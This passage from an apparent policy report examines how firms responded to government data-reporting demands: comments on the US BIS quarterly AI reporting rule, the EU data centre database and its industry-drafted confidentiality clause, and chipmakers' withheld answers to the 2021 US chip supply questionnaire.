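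Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, wanted employees to be able to tell BIS when their company's reports were misleading. It also suggested quarterly interviews with staff selected by BIS rather than the company. Both ideas address vague answers better than resubmission deadlines do. But Palisade suggested that employees write to the same email address that firms would use for their notices. Anyone who broke into that inbox could have learned which employees had accused their employers and what they had alleged.

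These groups also worried that under a quarterly schedule, a firm could decide on a large training run just after filing and be well into it before the next notice was due. The six-monthly reports that industry preferred would have doubled the time between notices. MIRI wanted firms to report a new plan for a large run within about a week, and Palisade suggested five days for major jumps in capability. Encode Justice, a youth movement on AI policy, called the rule "narrow" and "non-burdensome" in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. It asked that BIS be able to request information outside the schedule, for example in the two weeks before a model's release.

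### How many commenters raised security

The table compares the 14 organisations whose requests are public in enough detail to classify. It isn't a census of everyone who commented.

| Commenter | Schedule and workload | Protection of reported data |
|---|---|---|
| SIIA | Once or twice a year; BIS's estimate too low | Isolated storage, no email, clarity on information requests, less data |
| CCIA | Once or twice a year; 60 days for answers | Published protocols, safer submission, exemption from information requests, less data |
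| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Once a year; BIS's estimate too low | Confidentiality, secure storage, exemption from information requests |
| Anthropic | Twice a year; more time for answers | Secure handling |
| OpenAI | No known request | Limits on what BIS collects and how it uses it |
| Center for Data Innovation | Burden on open-source projects | None |
| Americans for Prosperity Foundation | Withdraw the rule; too much red tape | Says the rule puts proprietary information at risk |
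| METR | No request | Encrypted email, access controls, rules on sharing |
| Center for AI Policy | Keep quarterly reports | Encrypted file-sharing platform |
| MIRI | Quarterly, plus prompt reports of surprises | Levels of confidentiality, secure storage |
| Future of Life Institute | Quarterly, plus reports within a week | None for firms' reports |
| IAPS | Quarterly, plus reports on request | Criteria for wider sharing |
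| Palisade Research | Quarterly, plus notice within five days | None in its summary |
| Encode Justice | Quarterly, plus requests at critical times | None |

Eight of the 14 raised the security of the reported data: SIIA, CCIA, the Chamber, Anthropic, Americans for Prosperity Foundation, METR, the Center for AI Policy and MIRI. The last three supported the rule, so concern about a leak was not limited to its opponents. Six of the 14 complained about the frequency or burden of reporting. Five of those also raised security, and the sixth, the Center for Data Innovation, complained about burden alone.

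This overlap makes it impossible to tell from the count which motive was stronger. BIS also asked specifically about storage, so some commenters may have raised security only because it was on the list. SIIA and CCIA both discussed the schedule before storage, but BIS had asked its questions in that order, so the order is little evidence of their priorities. The Chamber did not follow BIS's list and still spent nearly all of its comment on the workload.

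The content of the requests is better evidence. SIIA criticized the emailing of passwords, which is a real weakness, and fixing it would not have reduced what the government learned. A firm that wanted only to obstruct the rule would gain nothing from an isolated server. The Chamber's request is general enough to fit almost any government form, and seems more like a standard precaution than a serious fear. None of the three associations said its members would answer less fully if BIS kept using email. CCIA came closest to linking protection with cooperation, writing that better safeguards would "foster trust between BIS and the private sector".

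Judging by the comments, industry's concern about breaches was probably genuine, but these firms seem to have cared at least as much about how often they would have to report. If BIS had improved security and changed nothing else, it would have met Anthropic's last request and the associations' shortest one, but most of the rest of their letters would still have applied.

### The proposal for cloud providers' foreign customers

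In January 2024, BIS had also proposed that US cloud providers verify the identities of their foreign customers. According to the Future of Life Institute's comment, the purpose was to prevent malicious cyber actors from misusing the providers' services. BIS also wanted to know when foreign customers used rented computers to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The quarterly reports would have covered US firms' own plans rather than their foreign customers' activities.

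CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended that BIS define a "large" model by a compute threshold and adjust that threshold over time. It wanted BIS to consult cloud providers so that the identity checks would work without becoming a costly burden. It also warned that checks in the United States alone would not achieve the broader goal, and advised BIS to coordinate its rules with allies.

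A laboratory that reports its own training plan pays for the report and is harmed if the plan leaks, but when a cloud provider reports a customer's training run, a leak mostly harms the customer, who may have no say in what the provider sends. The provider has reason to care about the customer's secrets only to the extent that the customer might leave, and a foreign customer can choose a provider outside the United States. A rule that covers only US firms therefore gives cloud providers a commercial reason to resist it, even if they fully trust the government's security. Harmonising rules across countries would weaken that reason, because customers would face similar checks elsewhere.

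One advantage of identity checks over a central register is that providers can keep most of the records themselves, so a thief can't get everyone's data from one agency. This advantage is smaller in AI than in most industries because a few cloud companies rent out most of the suitable hardware.

### The January survey and the end of the rule

The January 2024 survey was the only part of this programme that firms had to answer, and their replies could have shown whether they withheld information they considered secret. But neither the proposed rule nor the press release gives the number of firms that received the survey, the number that replied or how complete their answers were. BIS wrote that companies which had "already submitted complete information via the survey" would need to report only changes. That wording leaves open whether any answers were incomplete, so these documents don't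 show whether fear of a leak led any firm to withhold information. The confidentiality clause also prevents outsiders from checking the individual replies.

SIIA's comments refer to survey questions about performance benchmarks, tests for dangerous capabilities, the role of outside evaluators and when a company would "pause" development or deployment. SIIA thought several of these were badly framed. It said that outside evaluators are usually in no position to decide whether a model is fit for release, and that firms often think in terms of adding the right safeguards rather than pausing. A firm might give a short or evasive answer to a question that doesn't fit how it works, and an official could easily mistake this for secrecy.

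SIIA also noted that methods of counting a model's training compute vary. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, agreed on common principles only after BIS had sent out the January survey, so firms answering in good faith could have given figures that BIS could not compare.

Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version of the rule unless the next administration changed course. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which ended the instruction to collect regular reports before BIS had chosen between an inbox and an isolated server for receiving them. BIS's power to survey industry comes from the Defense Production Act. As long as Congress keeps renewing the Act, BIS can send AI firms another one-off survey, with the same protection for their answers and the same $10,000 fine for refusing to give them.

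## The European data centre database and its confidentiality clause

The US rule lapsed before any firm had filed a quarterly report under it. The European Union has a working register, but built it for energy policy rather than AI. Since 2024, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts (kW) of computing equipment have had to report on each site every year. A trade association and Microsoft proposed a clause that requires officials to keep each site's figures confidential, and the EU adopted it almost unchanged before the first deadline. Even so, the first round of reports covers only about a third of the estimated number of data centres in the EU.

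### What operators have to report

Article 12 of the Energy Efficiency Directive, which the EU revised in September 2023, requires member states to make the owners and operators of data centres publish information about any site whose computing equipment needs 500 kW or more of power. Operators may withhold information that EU or national law protects as a trade or business secret, and sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. The directive also requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to build a European database that shows the public only totals and averages. Firms and governments have disagreed about how the operators' duty to publish relates to this database.

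*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out what goes into the database. Operators first had to file by 15 September 2024, and since 2025 the deadline has been 15 May each year. They use a national reporting scheme if their country has one and otherwise file directly with the European Commission. Each report names the site, its owner, its operator and its municipality, and describes its backup power and cooling equipment. It also includes 24 indicators, among them power demand, floor area, energy and water use, waste heat, server performance, storage capacity, and incoming and outgoing data traffic.

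If every operator filed, an official could use the database to find the EU's large computing sites and see how much power each one uses. The official would still not know who rents the machines or what those customers are training, and would learn little about AI chips. The regulation measures server performance with a benchmark called SERT. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a Brussels trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, warned that SERT does not capture accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI work. *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), written by consultants for the European Commission, likewise states that the measure may have missed servers with graphics processors.

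### How the confidentiality clause became law

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), a draft dated 11 December, provided for publishing aggregated figures. It gave each member state access to the data from its own territory and the Commission access to all the data, but had no clause on the confidentiality of individual sites. If a journalist or a rival had asked for one site's figures, officials would have had to apply the EU's general rules on access to documents, which protect commercial interests but require officials to weigh those interests against the public interest.

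On 15 January 2024, DIGITALEUROPE proposed a new paragraph to fill that gap. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) found in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* that Microsoft had proposed an identical paragraph. The Commission put it into Article 5 of the final regulation with only small changes.

| | Draft, December 2023 | DIGITALEUROPE's amendments, January 2024 | Adopted regulation, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
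| What the database publishes | Aggregated figures | Aggregated figures | Aggregated figures |
| Reported figures for one site | No specific protection | Officials must keep them confidential | Officials must keep them confidential |
| Requests for access to documents | General rules apply | Site figures count as confidential commercial information | Site figures count as confidential commercial information |
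| Efficiency ratios calculated for one site | No specific protection | Confidential | Not in the confidentiality clause |
| Deletion of site figures | No date | Within two years at most | No date |

The Commission did not adopt DIGITALEUROPE's proposal that officials delete each site's figures once they had published the totals, and within two years at the latest. *Position Paper on the Draft Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024), from the German internet industry association eco, asked for a one-year limit, which the Commission did not adopt either. Its policy is that it may delete the data after ten years. Energy officials have a better reason than most to keep old figures, because they want to follow trends, but a single breach in 2033 could expose ten years of reports.

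The Commission also narrowed the clause in one respect. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the Commission to keep secret the efficiency ratios it calculates from each report. The best known is power usage effectiveness, a site's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. The Commission left these ratios out of both the clause and its explanatory paragraph. That gave it more room to plan a public label for each site, which it later did.

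Firms got secrecy for their site figures but had less success in shortening the form. eco listed 13 fields that it wanted removed, and the Commission dropped four: the number of server racks, the number of separate halls or expansion steps, battery time and cooling capacity. It kept all four measures of data traffic, which both associations had called commercially sensitive and irrelevant to energy efficiency. It also brought forward the deadline for colocation centres, where customers install their own servers in rented space, from May 2026 in the draft to September 2024 in the final version, but accepted partial figures on servers and storage for the first two rounds.

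The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. This is partly right, because the draft already limited the database to publishing aggregated figures. But the specific protection against access requests came from the industry's amendment.

### What firms said could go wrong

One of DIGITALEUROPE's reasons for secrecy was that rivals who knew how many racks (the frames that hold servers) a site had could work out what hardware it used and what services it sold. For example, a site with 10 megawatts (MW) of equipment in 1,000 racks averages 10 kilowatts (kW) per rack, which suggests ordinary servers. If the same 10 MW is spread over only 100 racks, the average is 100 kW, and the site is probably running AI systems. DIGITALEUROPE also pointed out that the risk grows when a rival can see all the indicators together.

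eco objected to the same field for almost the opposite reason, arguing that racks vary too much for their number to reveal anything useful about power use or efficiency. Both associations may be right, since a figure that is useless to an energy official could still help a competitor who knows the market. But dropping the rack count removed only part of the risk. Operators still report their power demand and the floor area of their computer rooms, so anyone with the file can calculate the power per square metre, as the Commission's consultants did.

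DIGITALEUROPE also warned that figures on energy use and data traffic could help attackers choose strategically important sites. The warning is more convincing for traffic, which outsiders can't easily observe, than for energy, since a large site's power lines and cooling equipment are in plain view. The danger in this argument comes from officials releasing the figures, so an attacker wouldn't need to hack the database.

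The other main worry was that competitors and NGOs would use transparency laws to request the stored data. Lawful disclosure is clearly the biggest fear in these submissions, ahead of a breach or use by the government. The proposal to delete data would also have limited the damage from a breach, but its stated aim was to prevent public disclosure. Neither association asked the Commission to encrypt the database or limit how many officials could open it. DIGITALEUROPE did raise the security of confidential data in colocation centres, but its concern was that customers would have to give sensitive figures to their landlords, which might also be their competitors.

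AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, a joint investigation with the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, argues that technology companies wanted to keep useful figures from local opponents of new data centres. It cites an estimate that projects worth at least $156 billion were blocked or stalled in the United States in 2025. According to AlgorithmWatch, Microsoft also warned the Commission about requests from NGOs. Concern for trade secrets could also explain that warning, because an NGO that obtained the figures would probably publish them, and competitors could then read them. But a company that feared only its competitors would have had less reason to single out NGOs.

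### Who reported in the first round

By 20 June 2025, nine months after the first deadline, the European Commission's consultants had data on 770 data centres. They estimated that the EU had 2,199, so the response rate was 35 percent. Schmidt and Joyner give it as 36 percent. The table shows the seven countries with the most data centres.

| Country | Estimated centres | Centres that reported | Share | Reporting centres above 500 kW |
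|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 262 |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 114 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 39 |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% | 21 |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% | 37 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 18 |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% | 7 |
| EU total | 2,199 | 770 | 35% | 608 |

The consultants had no usable reports from Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia or Slovenia.

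The 35 percent figure is a poor measure of compliance. The consultants took much of their estimate of 2,199 from Data Center Map, an online directory that operators join voluntarily, and added information from national associations and other sources. They could not tell how many of these centres exceeded 500 kW, so the estimate may include many with no duty to report. It may also miss centres that their owners never advertised. Similarly, only 608 of the 770 centres counted were known to be above the threshold. The others were smaller or had not given a usable power figure. A true compliance rate would compare the 608 with the number of EU centres above 500 kW, which nobody knows.

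Germany's response rate depends heavily on which figures are used. Elsewhere in their study, the consultants put the number of German centres at 529 instead of 456, which would cut the rate from 73 to 63 percent. German law also requires reports from 300 kW upwards, and counting only the 262 reports from centres above 500 kW, against the original estimate of 456, gives 57 percent. The same calculation gives 43 percent for France, so Germany still leads, but by a smaller margin.

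Governments caused some of the gaps. Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late. Ireland struggled to set up a system for collecting it, so its 15 percent is not necessarily a sign of secrecy by the large US cloud companies with sites there. According to the consultants, these three countries have more than a third of the EU's data centres. No country could give the consultants a full count of the data centres on its territory, and the Commission had trouble identifying all the operators that should file. Many operators therefore ran little risk of detection if they didn't file, so stronger confidentiality protection would probably have done little to persuade them.

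Estonia supplied figures for three centres, but the consultants excluded them because they were ranges rather than exact numbers. When the consultants followed up with countries that had sent little or nothing, their questionnaire for operators offered ranges as tick-box answers. They received only one reply, and it contained only ranges. If that reply came from Estonia, the respondent may have given ranges because the form offered them, rather than to report as little as possible.

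The consultants' breakdown by size leaves out 72 of the 770 centres because they had no usable power figure, and 31 of these were Dutch. The consultants noticed the missing Dutch figures but did not explain them. The text of the study puts the share of centres without a figure at a little over 2 percent, which does not match its own table. Power demand is the database's closest measure of computing capacity, so a compute registry with the same gap would be missing some of its most useful data.

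The confidentiality rules also protect operators much less than they seem to in countries with very few reports. The Commission publishes averages for a particular type or size of data centre only if at least three centres fall into the category, but it has no such minimum for a country's total power, energy and water use. Croatia, Hungary, Latvia and Malta each had one reporting centre, so their published totals are the exact figures for a single site. The Croatian site had 0.88 MW of equipment and used 7.71 gigawatt-hours of energy and 280 cubic metres of water. The study does not name the site, but a competitor in a small market might be able to guess which it is. Operators in such countries therefore have a reason to wait for others to file first.

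### Errors, blank fields and confidentiality

The consultants judged 76.8 percent of the reporting centres reliable, which they rounded to about 80 percent in their conclusion. They counted a centre as reliable if its figures fell within plausible ranges, and nobody compared those figures with meter readings. The result is also hard to reproduce, because 183 centres failed a check on operating hours but the same table lists only 151 as potentially unreliable overall. Some operators reported more full-load hours than there are in a year, and one figure implied less than five watts of equipment per square metre.

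Errors like these seem to come from confusion more than secrecy, since an operator that wanted to mislead the Commission would have done better to send a plausible false figure. Many operators probably mixed up their units or typed a number into the wrong field, and the Commission's software had no automatic checks to catch this.

The blank fields also suggest that secrecy was not the main problem, at least among operators that filed. About 97 percent of centres gave usable figures for total energy use, which firms had described as sensitive. They did so even though operators could omit this figure in the first round if they explained the technical reasons. Only 73 percent gave usable figures for the temperature of waste heat, which is inconvenient to measure but would be of little interest to a competitor. (These averages seem to exclude the Netherlands.) If fear of disclosure had determined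 which fields operators left blank, energy use should have had more gaps than waste heat.

This test has two weaknesses. The operators most worried about secrecy may not have filed at all, and the consultants did not see all the fields. After they signed a declaration of confidentiality, the Commission gave them anonymised data on selected indicators, which did not include data traffic, server performance or storage capacity. DIGITALEUROPE objected most strongly to the traffic fields, so the study can't show whether operators left blank the fields they considered most sensitive.

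The consultants' survey does not settle the question either. The consultants asked operators about the website, technical faults, the instructions and the time they had spent, but the printed questionnaires contain no question on whether confidentiality concerns had affected the answers. The subject comes up only in a list of suggestions, one of which is to keep protecting sensitive business information. The consultants also set aside eight of the 20 respondents to the operator survey because they had not taken part in the reporting scheme, although those eight could have explained why some operators stay out.

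The remaining answers were mostly about inconvenience. In a separate workshop poll, 75 percent of 71 participants rated the reporting scheme as difficult or fairly difficult. About 40 percent of the operators in the survey needed more than eight hours to report, often for several sites, while a similar share finished in under two hours. Even the longer time is a small burden for a company that runs a data centre, but it may still deter an operator that expects no penalty.

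One of the consultants' explanations for missing data is confidentiality under private contracts. A colocation operator provides the building, power and cooling, but its customers own the servers and the information about them. Contracts often forbid the operator to share this information without the customer's consent. The Commission's promise to keep a report secret does not release the operator from that contract. The regulation lets colocation operators collect figures from customers through an anonymous internal system, which may help in a building with many customers but not in one with a single large customer.

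In its response to the consultants' second study, DIGITALEUROPE (2025) came closer to linking security with incomplete reports. It wanted the Commission to replace national databases with a single European one. It argued that this would reduce the risk of accidental disclosure, address concerns about operators withholding sensitive information because national safeguards were too weak, and let operators submit complete data. It also proposed a secure Commission-run platform where landlords and tenants could enter their figures without showing them to each other.

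DIGITALEUROPE was claiming that better protection would lead to fuller reports, a claim missing from the US comments. It gave no figures to support this, however, and a single database would also spare its members from filing in several national systems. National authorities told the Commission's consultants that they used encryption and two-factor authentication, though some of their systems kept poor records of who had changed what. Moving all the data to one place would remove the weakest national databases, but would also leave thieves with only one target. Germany, which has its own national scheme, had the highest response rate in the EU.

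### Would publication make operators stop reporting?

Sources close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that the Commission thinks operators might stop reporting if it published the figures for each site, even though the law requires them to report. This is plausible, since firms are more willing to give figures to the state than to the public. Some would probably stop if authorities rarely punish those that don't report.

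The low response rate does not disprove this, because it might have been even lower without the clause. The clause was in force before the first reports arrived, so there are no earlier figures for comparison. The second and third rounds were due in May 2025 and May 2026. If more operators filed in those rounds while the clause stayed the same, the increase would more likely be due to practice, better software or tougher enforcement than to secrecy.

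In December 2025, DIGITALEUROPE complained that France, Spain and Italy were requiring operators to publish detailed information about each site on their own websites. Operators there can ask for exemptions to protect commercial secrets, but they have to justify each one. In the first round, 33 percent of centres in these three countries reported (198 of an estimated 607), compared with 21 percent in the rest of the EU excluding Germany. So there is no sign that the prospect of publication deterred operators from reporting.

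This comparison supports few further conclusions. The three countries may not all have made their demands clear before the first deadline, and estimates of the number of data centres are weak everywhere. France, at 50 percent, also accounts for most of the result, while Italy reached only 13 percent. Still, there is no sign in these figures that the threat of publication had a large effect.

Germany could help to separate the effect of secrecy on reporting from that of enforcement. AlgorithmWatch reports that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the German trade association Bitkom have lobbied for Germany to classify information on individual sites as a business secret too, citing the EU clause as a reason to harmonise the rules. They would have had little reason to lobby if German law already gave them this secrecy. If Germany's register makes site figures public, its high response rate is strong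 evidence against the Commission's view. But if German authorities also fine operators that don't file, the fines may explain the high rate.

The consultants found that penalties in some national schemes motivate operators to report on time, but they did not compare response rates in countries with and without penalties. Germany's experience with fining companies that fail to publish their accounts suggests that firms will publish even sensitive figures if the fines are high enough. If so, the Commission's worry would be as much an argument for better enforcement as for secrecy.

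The industry's requests after it won the clause suggest that its objections to the form went beyond fear of disclosure. The clause should have largely satisfied a firm that feared only that officials would release its figures. By December 2025, DIGITALEUROPE was asking the Commission to confirm that site data was confidential by default throughout the EU, which was a reasonable request if some countries were making operators publish it. But it also wanted the traffic fields removed from the form, although the clause already protected them, and again argued that they were irrelevant to energy efficiency.

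DIGITALEUROPE also opposed showing a site's total energy use on the planned public label. It argued that competitors could use the figure to estimate a site's computing capacity and customer base, and that publishing it would make large sites look bad even if they were efficient. The second argument is about reputation rather than secrecy, so a confidentiality clause could address it only by permanently withholding the figure from the public.

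### The Aarhus dispute and the rating scheme

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the confidentiality clause could violate EU transparency rules, in particular the EU's obligations under the Aarhus Convention. This international treaty gives the public rights to environmental information, to a say in environmental decisions and to legal remedies. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention, could not recall a comparable case. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, called the clause a clear violation.

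Kristina Irion, an information law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, objected to presuming that all the information deserves protection. She argued that officials should decide case by case, which would still let them protect real trade secrets. A site's water use might become public, for example, while its data traffic stayed secret. This would suit a register whose fields differ widely in sensitivity, but firms would lose the certainty that the industry's amendment gave them about what officials might release.

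Critics also argue that the clause conflicts with the directive it is supposed to implement. AlgorithmWatch points out that Article 12 generally requires operators to publish their data and allows secrecy only as an exception. The clause, however, makes every figure for an individual site confidential. DIGITALEUROPE replies that the directive limits the European database to aggregated data and that lawmakers never meant to make detailed site figures public.

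The regulation's wording allows both readings. The clause binds the Commission and the member states but does not mention operators. According to the Commission's explanatory paragraphs, operators should "make public" the required information as well as send it to the database. France, Spain and Italy can therefore argue that officials must guard their copy of the data while operators publish theirs. On that reading, the clause protects much less than it seems to, because the same figures would appear on the operator's website unless they qualified as a trade secret.

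The Commission has taken a stricter line in private. In early 2025, a senior official reminded national authorities by email that they were "obliged to keep confidential" all information on individual data centres. When Schmidt and Joyner asked about the amendment, the Commission declined to reply on the record. An EU official said anonymously that the Commission had received many comments on confidentiality and had adopted a text reflecting them, as it usually does. Microsoft said it supported greater transparency about data centres and was taking steps towards it, while protecting confidential business information. DIGITALEUROPE did not respond.

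The European Commission had meanwhile prepared a scheme for rating individual data centres. From 26 March to 23 April 2026, it invited feedback on a draft regulation that largely kept the confidentiality clause. In May, 35 members of the European Parliament wrote to the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, asking her to delete what they called Microsoft's amendment. Joyner and Schmidt (2026), in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*, report that the members accused the Commission of failing to balance commercial confidentiality against the public interest.

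The Commission has since published the scheme, but critics remain dissatisfied. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026), the labels give efficiency ratios and omit the underlying figures on each site's electricity, water and waste heat. People living near a data centre cannot tell from a ratio how much water it takes, and a very large site can be efficient and still strain the local supply. Ratios are also less useful to competitors than the underlying figures, since they do not show the size of a site.

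For *Data Centre Silence* (2026), journalists at the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports had already sent freedom-of-information requests to all 27 member states for the full set of indicators and asked the Commission for a sample. DIGITALEUROPE had warned about such requests in 2024. The journalists say they met "a wall of silence", and in September 2026 Lighthouse Reports filed a complaint with the committee that reviews compliance with the convention.

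The committee cannot strike down an EU regulation, but a finding against the Commission would put pressure on it to change the clause. Firms would then learn how far they can rely on a promise of secrecy that may conflict with a treaty. They would have less at stake if the Commission had accepted the two-year limit on storage. Without that limit, a rule change could allow disclosure of every report since 2024, including those from operators that filed because they trusted the clause.

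## What chipmakers left out of their answers to Washington in 2021

In 2021, the US Commerce Department asked the chip industry about a global chip shortage and put part of the answers on a public website. Outsiders can therefore see some of what chipmakers left blank, which they cannot do for individual European data centres because officials must keep each site's report secret. The department received more than 150 responses. Although it offered to keep sensitive answers confidential, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix did not name their customers. Chipmakers objected again in 2023, when the department wanted more detailed figures from subsidy applicants, but this time refusing could cost a company billions of dollars.

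### The questionnaire

By September 2021, the chip shortage had stopped production at US car plants. Suppliers suspected some customers of ordering two or three times what they needed, while customers complained that suppliers would not give them straight answers. *White House weighs invoking defense law to get chip data* (Leonard, 2021) reports that the Commerce Department had spent months asking how companies allocated their chips, and that many had refused to hand over business data.

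The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) appeared on 24 September, with answers due by 8 November. It had 13 questions for companies that design, make or distribute chips and 13 for companies that buy them. The most sensitive questions asked producers for:

- the products with the largest backlog of orders, and the past month's sales of each
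- each product's three largest customers and their shares of its sales
- how many days of inventory they held, including unfinished chips
- whether they had spare capacity or planned to add more
- how they divided scarce chips among customers

BIS asked buyers about their own orders and inventories. If sellers had named their customers, officials could have compared the two sets of answers and looked for buyers who were stockpiling. Compute registry designs that would have chipmakers report their sales depend on the same kind of comparison.

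BIS promised not to publish business secrets if the company marked them, cited a legal basis for withholding them, and supplied a public version of its answers. Companies uploaded both versions to regulations.gov, the website where US agencies publish comments. The confidential file's name had to begin with "BC" and the public file's name with "P".

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement for Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, which the agency wrote to get the questionnaire approved, contradicts this promise. It says twice that the department will protect confidential information, but its section on assurances of confidentiality says there are none, and that everything will be open to public review whatever the company has requested. This is probably standard wording for public comments that somebody forgot to change. But a cautious lawyer who found it would have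 had reason to worry, since the Supreme Court's 2019 test for withholding commercial data may depend on whether the agency gave an assurance of privacy.

The same document estimates that each form would take four hours to fill in and cost $148, at $37 an hour. Even if that estimate was a hundred times too low, the cost would have been only $14,800. Workload therefore doesn't explain the missing customer names, especially since a chipmaker can easily identify its three largest customers.

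### Objections before the deadline

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips to other companies' designs and had more than half of the world market for such manufacturing. TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, said in early October that the company "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data", according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). United Microelectronics, a smaller Taiwanese rival, also said it would protect its customers' information.

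Fang was not refusing to answer altogether. Nikkei Asia's *TSMC Weighs Response to U.S. Call for Supply Chain Disclosures* (2021) reports that TSMC saw ways to complete the questionnaire without compromising its clients. Kung Ming-hsin, a Taiwanese minister and TSMC board member, agreed.

Taiwan's economics ministry said that the island's chipmakers would not provide trade secrets without their customers' consent. The National Development Council stressed that Washington's request was voluntary and that companies could decide whether a question conflicted with their confidentiality agreements (Taipei Times, 2021). TSMC also faced pressure at home. An opposition legislator asked whether it would stay competitive if it gave Washington everything, and an investor asked a court to stop it from revealing customers' names to foreign governments.

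South Korea's trade ministry complained on 6 October that the request was "vast" and included "a number of operational secrets" (CGTN, 2021). A month later, the finance ministry said it had coordinated the level and content of the answers with the United States, according to eeNews Analog.

*South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data* (Lee and Yang, 2021) quotes an unnamed source who said that if all the data leaked, it would be "really easy for a client to choose one chipmaker over another". Samsung and SK Hynix mainly sell memory chips, and one design goes into many different devices, so a buyer who knew that one supplier had a full warehouse could push for a lower price and threaten to go elsewhere. TSMC's customers would find it harder to switch because it makes their chips to order.

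### What the companies filed

Samsung and SK Hynix submitted their answers only after a compromise. According to Hankyoreh's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* (2021), the US government reportedly let companies group their figures under headings such as "automotive", "PC" and "mobile" instead of listing clients. Asia Economy's *SK Hynix Emphasizes Memory Supply Stability in the US* confirms that SK Hynix agreed on this approach with the department. The companies had negotiated a minimal form of reporting, and because the request was voluntary, no company broke a rule by leaving information out.

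Caixin's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021) describes TSMC's public form. The table compares that form with what reporters learned about four other companies' answers.

| Company | Public version | Confidential version |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Revenue for 2019 and 2020, and each chip type's share of production; nothing on customer names, inventories or main bottlenecks | Two files |
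| Samsung | None; it asked for everything to stay confidential | The whole answer, without customer information |
| SK Hynix | Said it had no production delays or bottlenecks | Part of the answer, without details of individual clients |
| ASE (Taiwan) | Most columns blank | A data sheet |
| Tower Semiconductor (Israel) | Customers' industries, but no names | Not reported |

A company that left a blank in its public form may still have given the government the answer. TSMC may have put its inventory figures in one of its confidential files, and ASE may have answered everything in its data sheet. There is stronger evidence that companies withheld customer names. TSMC said that its response contained no customer-specific information, without making an exception for the confidential files. Samsung, which had asked to keep its entire response confidential, said the same.

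The Korean companies may have withheld more than names. ETNews' *Consider the scope of submissions from overseas companies such as TSMC* quotes a company official who understood that the filings contained only figures by field and basic production information. One anonymous official is weak evidence, but Kim, in *US May Increase Pressure for Additional Semiconductor Data*, also reports that the Korean companies gave the minimum necessary and worried about a second request.

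### Whether the department got enough

BIS had expected about 100 responses. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, published in January 2022, reported more than 150, including responses from nearly all the major chip producers. The department described the quantity and quality of the information as high, but said it was contacting companies that had not responded or had given less comprehensive answers than their peers.

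In November, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that every chief executive in the supply chain had promised her robust and complete data. In January she told reporters that "in a few instances" the department "didn't really get what we needed", and that officials would go company by company to get it. She declined to say which companies had fallen short (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*).

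The department's most striking figures came from buyers. Their median inventory of the chips they had most trouble getting fell from 40 days in 2019 to less than five days in 2021, and their median demand for those chips rose by as much as 17 percent. The department used a report by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US producers' trade body, rather than the producers' answers, to show how close to capacity chip factories were running. None of the statistics it published required any company's customer list.

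Customer names would have mattered more for finding hoarders, one of the request's main purposes. Raimondo said the survey showed no evidence of hoarding. The low median inventories suggest that it was not widespread, but a median can be low even if a few companies have very large stockpiles, and such companies had good reason not to answer. Without customer names, officials could not use sellers' records to find them.

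### The bargain behind the blanks

The request was voluntary, but Raimondo warned companies that she might force them to answer under the Defense Production Act, the law behind the later proposal for quarterly AI reports. "If they don't comply, then they'll leave me no choice," she said. The United States could also have compelled foreign chipmakers with operations in the country. The Act's fine would have been too small to worry them, but they had other reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. Samsung chose Texas for a new $17 billion factory around this time, and Congress was considering $52 billion for chip production and research.

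The department also had reasons to settle for totals by industry. It wanted to act on a shortage that was already closing factories, and two friendly governments had taken up their companies' complaints. Forcing companies to answer would probably have taken longer and caused a bigger diplomatic dispute. The totals gave officials some information to use and let the companies tell their customers that they hadn't identified them by name.

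The reporting-decision model predicts that companies will omit information that is sensitive and hard to check. The omissions fit the first part of this prediction fairly well. TSMC published revenue figures that its investors could already see and withheld its customers and inventories. The omissions fit the second part poorly, because anyone could see that a customer's name was missing, and buyers could have confirmed who supplied them. The chance of detection was close to 100 percent, but companies faced no penalty for leaving the field blank. Better checking would therefore achieve little for a registry if the agency did nothing about the gaps it found.

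Companies might have had stronger legal protection if Raimondo had carried out her threat to compel answers. Section 705 of the Act restricts disclosure of compelled answers, whereas the voluntary request relied on the department's policy and general trade secret laws. BIS later ran a compulsory survey, the *U.S. Microelectronics Industry Assessment Survey*, and told companies that it would share their answers outside government only in aggregate form. Outsiders therefore can't check whether companies answered more fully than in 2021.

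### Contracts, leaks and export controls

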